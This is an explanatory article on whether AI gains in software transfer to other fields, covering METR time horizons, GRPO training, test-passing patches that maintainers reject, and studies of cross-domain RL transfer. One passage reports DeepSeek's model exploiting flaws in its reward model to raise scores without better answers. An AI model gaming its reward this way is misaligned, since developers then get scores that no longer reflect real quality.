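# Why AI gains on software tasks may not transfer to novel reasoning, scientific discovery and physical work

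## What is the claim about transfer from software?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved faster at writing software than at most other kinds of work, and researchers disagree about how much to infer from those gains about other work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 the strongest models could finish tasks, mostly in programming, that take a skilled person about a working week. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, made the measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

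The models did much worse in METR's November tests on work that no computer can mark. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, and they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) succeed unaided at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and at 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers use the terms uneven capability or "jaggedness"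 when models are strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. The models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, including computer code. In post-training, the developer makes that predictor useful. The developer may show the model examples of good answers, and may also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure adjusts it toward those that score well. If the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, researchers call it a verifiable reward.

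### Measuring software skill in human hours

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. METR's announcement of the paper, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explained that they chose length because agents seemed to fail more from having to string many steps together than from lacking the skill for any single step.

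To find a horizon, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs the model six times on every task inside a harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

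p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, p is one half for any β. If h is one hour and β is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t, so the model reaches 80% (odds of four to one) on 15-minute tasks and 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, made much the same calculation for the best model of that spring. The 99% figure deserves little trust, because measuring it properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, as one of the paper's main authors points out in a later note for METR.

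A horizon is therefore an average over tasks that differ considerably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

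The next table shows how the horizon has grown. The first four rows use the enlarged task set that METR introduced as Time Horizon 1.1, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

| Model and release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
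| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

The intervals widen because METR began to run out of tasks that the models could not do. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in that set that should take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The figure of about a working week, which The Information gives for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes from the November update, for which METR added much longer tasks, so it is not quite on the same scale as the rows above. The direction of the trend is much less doubtful than any single value. METR first estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven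 months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months as the latest doubling time.

METR also cautions against equating an eight-hour horizon with eight hours of a professional's job. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, while an experienced employee already knows it and works faster. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists: a computer scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when they were scored on the work as a whole.

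Figures from OpenAI support this. The company estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. The rate doubled in seven months, but the agents still fail more than half of these tasks, which are far shorter than a week's work. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an expert in a particular field may finish a METR task in as little as a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs. An hour on METR's scale is therefore less work than an hour of an OpenAI researcher's day.

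### The argument

Those who doubt that the software gains will carry over reason roughly as follows.

1. AI systems have improved quickly at software largely because of conditions special to software, such as plentiful examples, cheap attempts and automatic checks on the result.
2. Unfamiliar reasoning, long research projects and physical work lack some or all of these conditions.
3. High scores on software are therefore weak evidence about what AI systems can do, or soon will do, in those fields.

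"Weak evidence" here means evidence that is about equally likely whether a claim is true or false. Suppose we want to know whether AI will soon be good at laboratory research. The strength of the software scores as evidence is the probability of seeing them if that skill is close, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is far off. If AI does well at software for reasons specific to software, high scores are about as likely in either case, so the ratio is near one and the scores should barely change anyone's mind.

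Ho recounts that Tamay Besiroglu applied METR's method to chess and found that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or even days. Those programs could not write a letter, and their strength at chess gave no sign of when a machine would. Ho concedes that the conversion from chess ratings to hours was speculative, though the comparison does not depend on the exact number. A more serious weakness is that a chess program of 1992 could only play chess, while the model that writes software in 2026 also drafts contracts and solves mathematics problems with the same network. Software scores must therefore be better evidence of other abilities than chess scores were, but how much better is disputed.

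The argument concerns three fields, each of which lacks something different. Unfamiliar reasoning means solving problems for which neither past examples nor a known method is much help, such as a game whose rules the player has to discover while playing. A computer can often check the answer, but there are few relevant examples. Long research projects run for weeks or years, and the researcher has to choose the question, decide what would count as an answer and wait for experiments to finish. Attempts are slow, and the researcher may find out late, or never, whether they succeeded. Physical work means perceiving, moving and handling things through a robot's body, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or wiring a fuse box. Every attempt takes real time and may break something.

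The argument allows for progress in these fields, since each may advance through its own data, checks or methods. It also accepts that the software gains are real, and its first premise is an attempt to explain them. Striking results outside software can fit the argument too, depending on the field. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the proof stands, novelty alone does not stop a model where such checking is available. The result would be much weaker evidence about fields in which no program can distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

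### Three kinds of transfer

The conclusion follows from the premises only if AI gains in software can't lead to gains in the slower fields by some other route. There are three possible routes, which people often discuss as if they were one.

Training transfer is an improvement in one field caused by training on another. A pianist who takes up the organ starts ahead of a beginner, for example, because some piano skills still apply. The best evidence would be an experiment with two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on programming, give the other either no extra training or an equal amount of training on something else, and then test both on tasks from other fields (out-of-domain tasks). A gain on programming tasks (in-domain tasks) would not show transfer.

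Joint progress means that scores in several fields rise together across successive models, whatever the cause. A pupil's marks in history and chemistry may both go up when she starts sleeping properly, although studying chemistry taught her no history. Similarly, new AI models tend to be built with more computing power, more data and better training methods. To detect joint progress, researchers can check across many models whether those that score higher in one field also score higher in others, and whether the gains come at similar rates. This comparison cannot show that software training caused the other gains, but a forecaster may not need to know the cause. If robot skill has reliably risen along with coding skill, a jump in coding is a reason to expect better robots for as long as the common cause continues, even if neither skill helps the other.

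Transfer through tools is progress in a field that happens because AI that writes software builds programs, simulators or better AI for it. To measure it, one would test whether those tools sped up the field's work, by how much, and which step then became the slowest, rather than test the coding model's own skill at that work. The closest measurement so far is of AI development itself. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR calls both numbers very uncertain. They also rest on tasks that are easy to check, so they don't show whether the same help would speed up a biology laboratory or a robot workshop.

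### Where the question comes from

The suspicion that machine skill spreads unevenly predates current AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and underrate their difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and shallow. The paradox is a reason to distrust intuitions about which tasks are hard for machines, but it sets no limit on what they can do, and they have since become good at recognising faces and speech. In the argument above, the obstacle is instead a shortage of data and quick checks, and supplying those might remove it.

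METR says the tasks behind its chart come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, though it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. In his note for METR, the main author quoted earlier estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

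Commentators fall into a few loose groups. Sceptics such as Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, object that the METR chart covers only software and requires success only half the time. Ethan Mollick takes a middle position. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judges Anthropic's newest model almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, a standard that deliberately excludes the physical world. Others expect general methods and more computing power to succeed in every field. Alex Albert of Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, wrote that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". A further group expects progress to come from AI that improves AI, and thezvi sees no clear bottleneck to this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

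## Why has software improved so fast?

The case against transfer starts from an explanation of why AI improved so fast at software. Most of the reasons concern programs themselves, such as how easily a computer can test them. Another is that AI companies employ many programmers and can use a model that programs in their own work. The distinction between reasons about programs and reasons about companies matters because a company can redirect its money to another field more easily than it can make that field's experiments cheap.

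### Work that is already text

Language models read and write text, and a program is text. A model that correctly predicts the next line of a program has done a small part of a programmer's job, but predicting the next line of a surgery textbook is not part of performing surgery. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives this as one reason AI has improved faster at coding than at other work. He argues that for most jobs, the available text describes the task or offers advice about it, but does not record the steps people took to do it. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

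Programmers also leave an unusually full public record of their steps. They keep code in repositories, which preserve every saved change. On GitHub, the main site for hosting repositories, a developer groups related changes into a "commit" and then opens a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review them and merge them into the main version. The original complaint, the proposed fix, the reviewers' objections and the final code are often stored together. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts the number of public repositories on GitHub at 395 million.

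The record has gaps because programmers rarely save discarded attempts or the conversations that settled a design. The fact that software is text also doesn't fully explain its fast improvement. Models have plenty of novels to learn from too, but no program can check whether a novel is good.

### Checking a program by machine

Programmers routinely write tests, which are short programs that run the main program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Anyone can then check a change by running the tests, without reading the code. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark of coding skill, uses such tests to score models on 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a problem report and the code from before the original fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes). The benchmark's software applies the patch, then runs tests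 that failed before the original fix, to check whether the patch solves the problem, and tests that already passed, to catch patches that break something else.

Developers can use the same kind of check as a reward in training. People write the tests once, often as part of their ordinary work, and a computer can then run them on millions of attempts.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one method for turning the results into a better model. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it to train the reasoning model that it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training repeats these steps:

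1. The model attempts the same task several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.
5. It adjusts the model so that attempts with positive values become more likely and attempts with negative values less likely. A cap keeps any single update small.

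In symbols, the value that attempt i receives, known as its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r_i is the attempt's score and r stands for all the scores in the group.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, it would have received +2.65, because the method gives more weight to a rare success. In the version that rewards only the final result, every word of an attempt gets the same value, so a pointless line in a program that passes becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

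If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean of zero, so every value is zero. The model then learns nothing from that task, however accurate the tests are. The same happens when all eight pass. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a developer may not notice, because the usual charts of training progress look stable even when the updates no longer have any effect.

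### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If a model passes each attempt with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both passes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is at least 83% when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, the range in which *DRIFT* (2026) treats the training signal as reliable. It falls to about 8% when the model passes once in a hundred attempts, and to less than 0.1% when it passes once in ten thousand.

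RL therefore depends on what a model has learned in pretraining, so public code helps at this stage too. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model using only RL after pretraining, and the share of problems it solved in a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company partly credits the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, which let the model produce plausible solutions for RL to reinforce.

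DeepSeek had earlier found a more limited benefit from RL. In samples of many answers to each question, RL made the most common answer right more often but did not raise the share of questions with at least one right answer. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that RL seemed to make the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, rather than improve its underlying ability. The experiment used a small model and about 144,000 mathematics questions, so it may be weak evidence about much longer training of larger models.

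Developers can help models learn from harder tasks by sampling more attempts at each one. DeepSeek used 64 per question in 2024 and 16 for R1. With 64 attempts, a model that passes once in a hundred tries gets both passes and failures almost half the time. Another approach, used in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), is to give the model the start of a correct solution and have it finish the rest. A model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's hard problems, even with 16 attempts at each, and supplying part of the solution made many of the others usable for training. But this only works if someone already has a solution, which is seldom true of an open research question.

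*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed, across saved versions of the models it trained. This would fit with failed groups wasting training, but weaker models also fail more problems, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether the failures cause poor performance or result from it.

### Building the practice tasks

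As a model improves, it starts to pass every attempt at tasks that used to produce mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, warns that this shrinks the set of tasks useful for training. The developer has to keep finding tasks that the model passes only some of the time.

Each such task needs an environment, which consists of a starting situation, the tools the model may use, and a way to score the result. A software repository supplies much of this. An old bug report describes the task, the saved history contains the earlier version of the code, and the project's tests score the attempt. In most other work, someone would have to build all three parts from scratch.

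Even in software, this can be slow. Reed, citing Mechanize, a company that builds environments, reports that each environment takes an engineer about a week and targets a single failure seen in a leading model. He infers that AI companies are buying skills one at a time. One supplier's account is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the experiments on transfer are a better test of whether models can use a skill beyond the tasks they were trained on. Mechanize's account does suggest that automatic scoring still leaves people with a good deal of work.

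### How many attempts a field can afford

A failed program usually wastes only a little computer time. The developer runs it in an isolated copy of the system, discards the copy and starts again, and thousands of computers can do this at once.

| Activity | Time per attempt | Running at once | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 1 minute | 10,000 machines | 14.4 million a day |
| Robot trials | 1 minute | 1 robot | at most 1,440 a day |
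| Laboratory assay (a test on a biological or chemical sample) | 3 days | 1 bench position | about 120 a year |

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 5.3 million attempts, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. At these rates, the 10,000 machines could check that many in nine hours, not counting the time the model needs to write its answers. One robot would need ten years of nonstop work, and one bench position would need about 44,000 years.

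The robot and the laboratory are slow for different reasons. In the table, a robot trial takes no longer than a software test, and the whole gap comes from having one robot against 10,000 machines. A company could close the gap by buying robots, if it could also pay for the space, the repairs and the people who put objects back after each trial. Data from other sources may also reduce the number of trials a robot needs. More benches would help the laboratory less, because any method that learns from its own results has to wait for them. DeepSeek collected its attempts in 650 successive rounds of 8,192, and each round used the model improved by the previous one. Nobody would train a laboratory system by this recipe, but even with 8,192 bench positions working at once, 650 three-day rounds would take more than five years.

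Waiting for test results has already slowed progress on some software tasks. DeepSeek's R1 model did better than 96% of human competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site where solutions are short programs that a computer can check quickly. On software engineering, which involves larger bodies of code, *DeepSeek-R1* reports no large improvement over the company's previous model. It attributes this to slow evaluations, which had kept DeepSeek from using RL there on a large scale. This is the developer's own explanation and was not tested in a controlled comparison, but it is persuasive because the two kinds of task are similar. DeepSeek planned to continue training while evaluations ran in the background, which can reduce the time lost when results take minutes or hours but helps less when they take months.

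### Companies that want the product

AI companies can use a better coding model as soon as it is ready, and they already employ people who can judge its work. According to Reed, the industry once set itself apart by pursuing general intelligence but has since narrowed its efforts to coding and AI research. Its leaders hope that models good at both will help them build the next ones faster.

Some of software's lead may reflect where companies put their money and best engineers, which would have pushed it ahead even if software were no easier for AI to learn than law or accounting. That part of the lead could shrink if companies put the same effort into another field. Its size is hard to estimate because companies invest where training works, so the effort and the favourable conditions have grown together.

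### When passing the tests is not enough

Even in software, a program can pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

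The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To account for this apparent disagreement among reviewers, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. The models' adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, and the tests had missed it.

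The models in the study date from mid-2024 to autumn 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each had one try and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and expects better instructions would fix many of the faults. Test scores also appeared to rise faster than maintainers' approval rates, by about 10 percentage points a year. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4 points with a standard error of 12, so it is unclear whether the gap is widening.

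Demirer and colleagues studied how programmers' output changes after they adopt AI tools. They combined GitHub records with Microsoft's data on the use of its own coding tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the output of the two changed. The table gives the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, and for interactive agents, which edit and run code while the programmer supervises.

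| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The economists found that with all three generations of tool combined, including agents that work alone, commits rose by 180%, but releases, the numbered versions that people can install, rose by only 30%. App stores show a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025's surge to about 100,000 in April 2026, but new apps as a group were used no more in their first three months than before.

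Programmers who adopt a tool may be starting a busy period anyway, which would exaggerate the tool's apparent effect. To test for this, the economists ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a rise of about 23%. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the gain from agents, but not most of it. The figures for releases are less reliable than those for commits because they cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool.

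The economists blame people's limited time, and not faulty tests, for the shrinking gains. Someone still has to review the code, fit it into the project and decide when to publish. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If that effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the next stage's output by no more than

(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

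Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its supply from the previous stage rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily that supply can replace human effort. Estimates from autocomplete put θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, which gives a ceiling of about 1.59, or a gain of 59%. Interactive agents far exceeded this ceiling for files because they edit files as well as write code. The ceiling therefore rises as AI takes over later stages. The economists call their model highly stylised and its parameters suggestive, and warn that the numbers may not apply to other fields.

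### Rewards for work that no test can check

If models improved at coding even though tests capture only part of what makes code good, perhaps other fields can also progress with imperfect checks. Developers now build such checks from rubrics, which are lists of criteria like those teachers use to mark essays. Another model reads each answer, decides which criteria the answer meets and adds up their weights. A rubric for medical advice might give points for naming a dangerous symptom and for telling the patient when to seek help. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that an exact check can decide.

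Rubrics also help when every attempt in a group fails. Eight flawed answers may receive different scores, so GRPO can still reinforce the least flawed. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewards with a range of values for this reason.

There is some evidence that adding rubrics to exact checks helps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that used exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone. Another study in the survey used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that still reached the correct answer. Checking only the answer would reward those solutions.

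Late in R1's training, DeepSeek added rewards from a model it had trained to judge how helpful an answer was. In that final stage, R1's score rose from 62% to 88% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 76% to 92% on ArenaHard, two benchmarks of general helpfulness. However, a language model judges the answers on both benchmarks, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the examples that trained its reward model. Part of the gain may therefore come from R1 learning to write answers that language models rate highly.

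DeepSeek found that with longer training, its model increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model, earning higher scores without giving better answers, a failure called reward hacking. The company used rewards for helpfulness only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, and it did not use learned graders for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and calls large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. Later models may be harder to fool when they act as graders, but in November 2026 METR still found them worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

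Better graders would help most on tasks where the hard part is judging a finished answer, such as an essay or a legal memo. They would help less in experimental science and robotics. A model can grade a plan for an experiment in seconds, but if the plan's merit depends on how cells respond over three days, the grade is a guess until someone runs the experiment.

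## Does training on code and mathematics help elsewhere?

Most research on RL for reasoning uses mathematics and code, where answers can be checked automatically. If training on those subjects also made models better at law, medicine or chemistry, the lack of automatic checks in those fields would matter much less. Several groups have tested whether training transfers between fields and found that some of it does. Transfer was strongest between similar fields and on easier problems, and it depended heavily on what the model could do beforehand.

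### Eighteen open models

The broadest of these tests, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), compared 18 models trained with RL with their base models, meaning the same models before that round of RL. All 18 came from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and their makers had disclosed the training data. Of the 16 benchmarks, four covered mathematics, seven covered programming and five covered "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables.

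They used two measures. The simpler one is a weighted difference in accuracy:

Δ = Σ N_t R_t (A_t − B_t) / Σ N_t R_t

Here A_t is the trained model's accuracy on benchmark t, B_t is the base model's, N_t is the number of problems and R_t is how many times the researchers ran the benchmark. A model that gains two points on a test of 1,000 problems and loses ten on a test of 100 comes out 0.9 points ahead. The other measure is an odds ratio:

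θ = Σ N_t R_t A_t (1 − B_t) / Σ N_t R_t B_t (1 − A_t)

An odds ratio above 1 means the trained model did better. It shows gains on hard tests more clearly than the plain difference in scores does. A rise from 50% to 52% gives a ratio of 1.08, while a rise from 2% to 4% gives 2.04, although both are gains of two percentage points.

Compared with their base models, the 18 models gained an average of 2.87 percentage points on benchmarks from their training fields (in-domain) and lost an average of 3.19 points on the others (out-of-domain). Eight of the 18 did worse than their base models in-domain, and 12 did worse out-of-domain. Four models' out-of-domain scores changed by more than 20 points, and three of those four fell. Without these four models, the average change is a loss of 0.5 points in-domain and 0.3 points out-of-domain, so they account for the in-domain gain and most of the out-of-domain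 loss.

Some of the big swings probably reflect whether the model answered in a format the marking program can read. Skywork-o1 fell from 64% to 7% on TabFact, a test of whether a table supports a statement, where guessing would score about 50%. The base model of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B is a programming model, yet it scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises. After RL it scored 77%, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 11% to 80%. It seems unlikely that the base model was that bad at simple programs. Score changes caused by answer format are poor evidence about whether a skill has transferred.

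### Three runs from one starting point

The 18 developers also used different methods and mixtures of data, so Hu and colleagues ran their own controlled experiment. They started with a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It had already learned to reason step by step from DeepSeek-R1's answers. They trained three copies on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge questions from many subjects. All three runs used GRPO with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent on some of the tests.

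| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programs that use existing libraries) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
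| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical examinations) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

In the controlled run, training on mathematics helped with most kinds of programming, but training on code helped much less with mathematics, and the GSM8K score fell by almost five points. Hu and colleagues describe mathematics and code as helping each other, but the evidence that code helps mathematics comes mainly from the 18 published models. Among these, the models trained only on code gained an average of 15.4 points on mathematics, and that average includes the model whose GSM8K score jumped from 11% to 80%. The effect of code on mathematics is the one that matters for a question about software skill, and the controlled run gives little evidence that code helps.

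The mathematics-trained and code-trained models both did significantly worse than the base model on the knowledge-intensive tests as a group. Scores fell sharply in finance but hardly changed in law, and the code-trained model gained 4.6 points on PubMedQA but lost almost four on MedQA. Hu and colleagues ran most of these benchmarks only once, so I would not read much into the smaller differences.

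The knowledge-trained model improved on all four mathematics tests, by 0.5 to 4.4 points, and Hu and colleagues found the overall gain statistically significant. Yet it did worse than the base model on the knowledge tests. The researchers suggest that looser kinds of reasoning include the stricter kinds, so practice at looser reasoning also improves stricter reasoning. A more mundane explanation is that this model was already good at mathematics, and almost any practice at reaching a definite answer made it more consistent.

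To see why some fields help each other, the researchers had one model solve 1,470 of the benchmark tasks and another label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, calculating or checking. They compared the mix of steps between fields using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero for identical mixes and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks. This fits the idea that fields with similar reasoning help each other. But the divergence cannot explain why knowledge training helped mathematics while mathematics training did not help knowledge tasks, because it is the same in both directions.

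The researchers also repeated the mathematics run with a different RL algorithm and got much the same result. Longer training widened the gap. After 100 steps the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. But when they started from Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta, mathematics training raised scores in the other fields by 1.4 points, which was also statistically significant. Hu and colleagues stress that the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains stayed at about five points. For a forecaster, it matters more that scores in the other fields rose with one starting model and fell with another.

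### Familiar fields gain more

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) divided the fields more finely. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with automatic rewards in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. To test transfer, they drew 3,000 problems from each field, trained separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models on each field, and tested every copy on all six.

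Training on other fields improved the model's performance in mathematics, code and science. Its performance in logic, simulation and tables improved much only when it trained on that same field. The simulation result is surprising because those tasks involve code. The model has to predict a short program's output, or work out its input, without running it. Training the model to write programs helped little with this, so skills do not always transfer between tasks that share a subject.

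Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining. Their base models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on any kind of reasoning could bring out abilities the models already had in those subjects. The models had seen few logic grids, so training had less existing ability to draw on. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not vary the pretraining data.

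The gains also depended on difficulty. Training on other fields readily improved scores on easy mathematics and code tests, but it helped much less on the harder AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. It barely improved scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids. This suggests that such training may do little for unfamiliar reasoning, though the models were small and solved hardly any ARC-AGI puzzles to begin with.

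Some of the transfer to easy tests may again come from learning how to answer. Base models have had little training in following instructions, so any RL can teach them to finish their reasoning and present an answer properly. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training each copy until its accuracy stopped rising and by repeating the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model that follows instructions better. That model showed a very similar pattern.

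Keeping mainly the difficult mathematics problems in the training data raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the coding score on HumanEval from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training a model on harder problems in one subject may therefore make it worse at easier tasks in another.

Models trained mostly on one subject can score very unevenly across tasks. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained mostly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru. On Zebra Puzzle, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the mathematics model scored 0.5%, while the Guru model, which had been trained on such puzzles, scored 45.2%. The test gives partial credit, so a score that close to zero may also reflect the mathematics model's unfamiliarity with the required answer format.

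### Learning from its own attempts

The training method may matter as much as the field. Besides RL, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers from a person or a stronger model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using the same mathematics problems and base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. One copy of the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and another learned by RL, with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three groups of four tests.

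| Tests | Before | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

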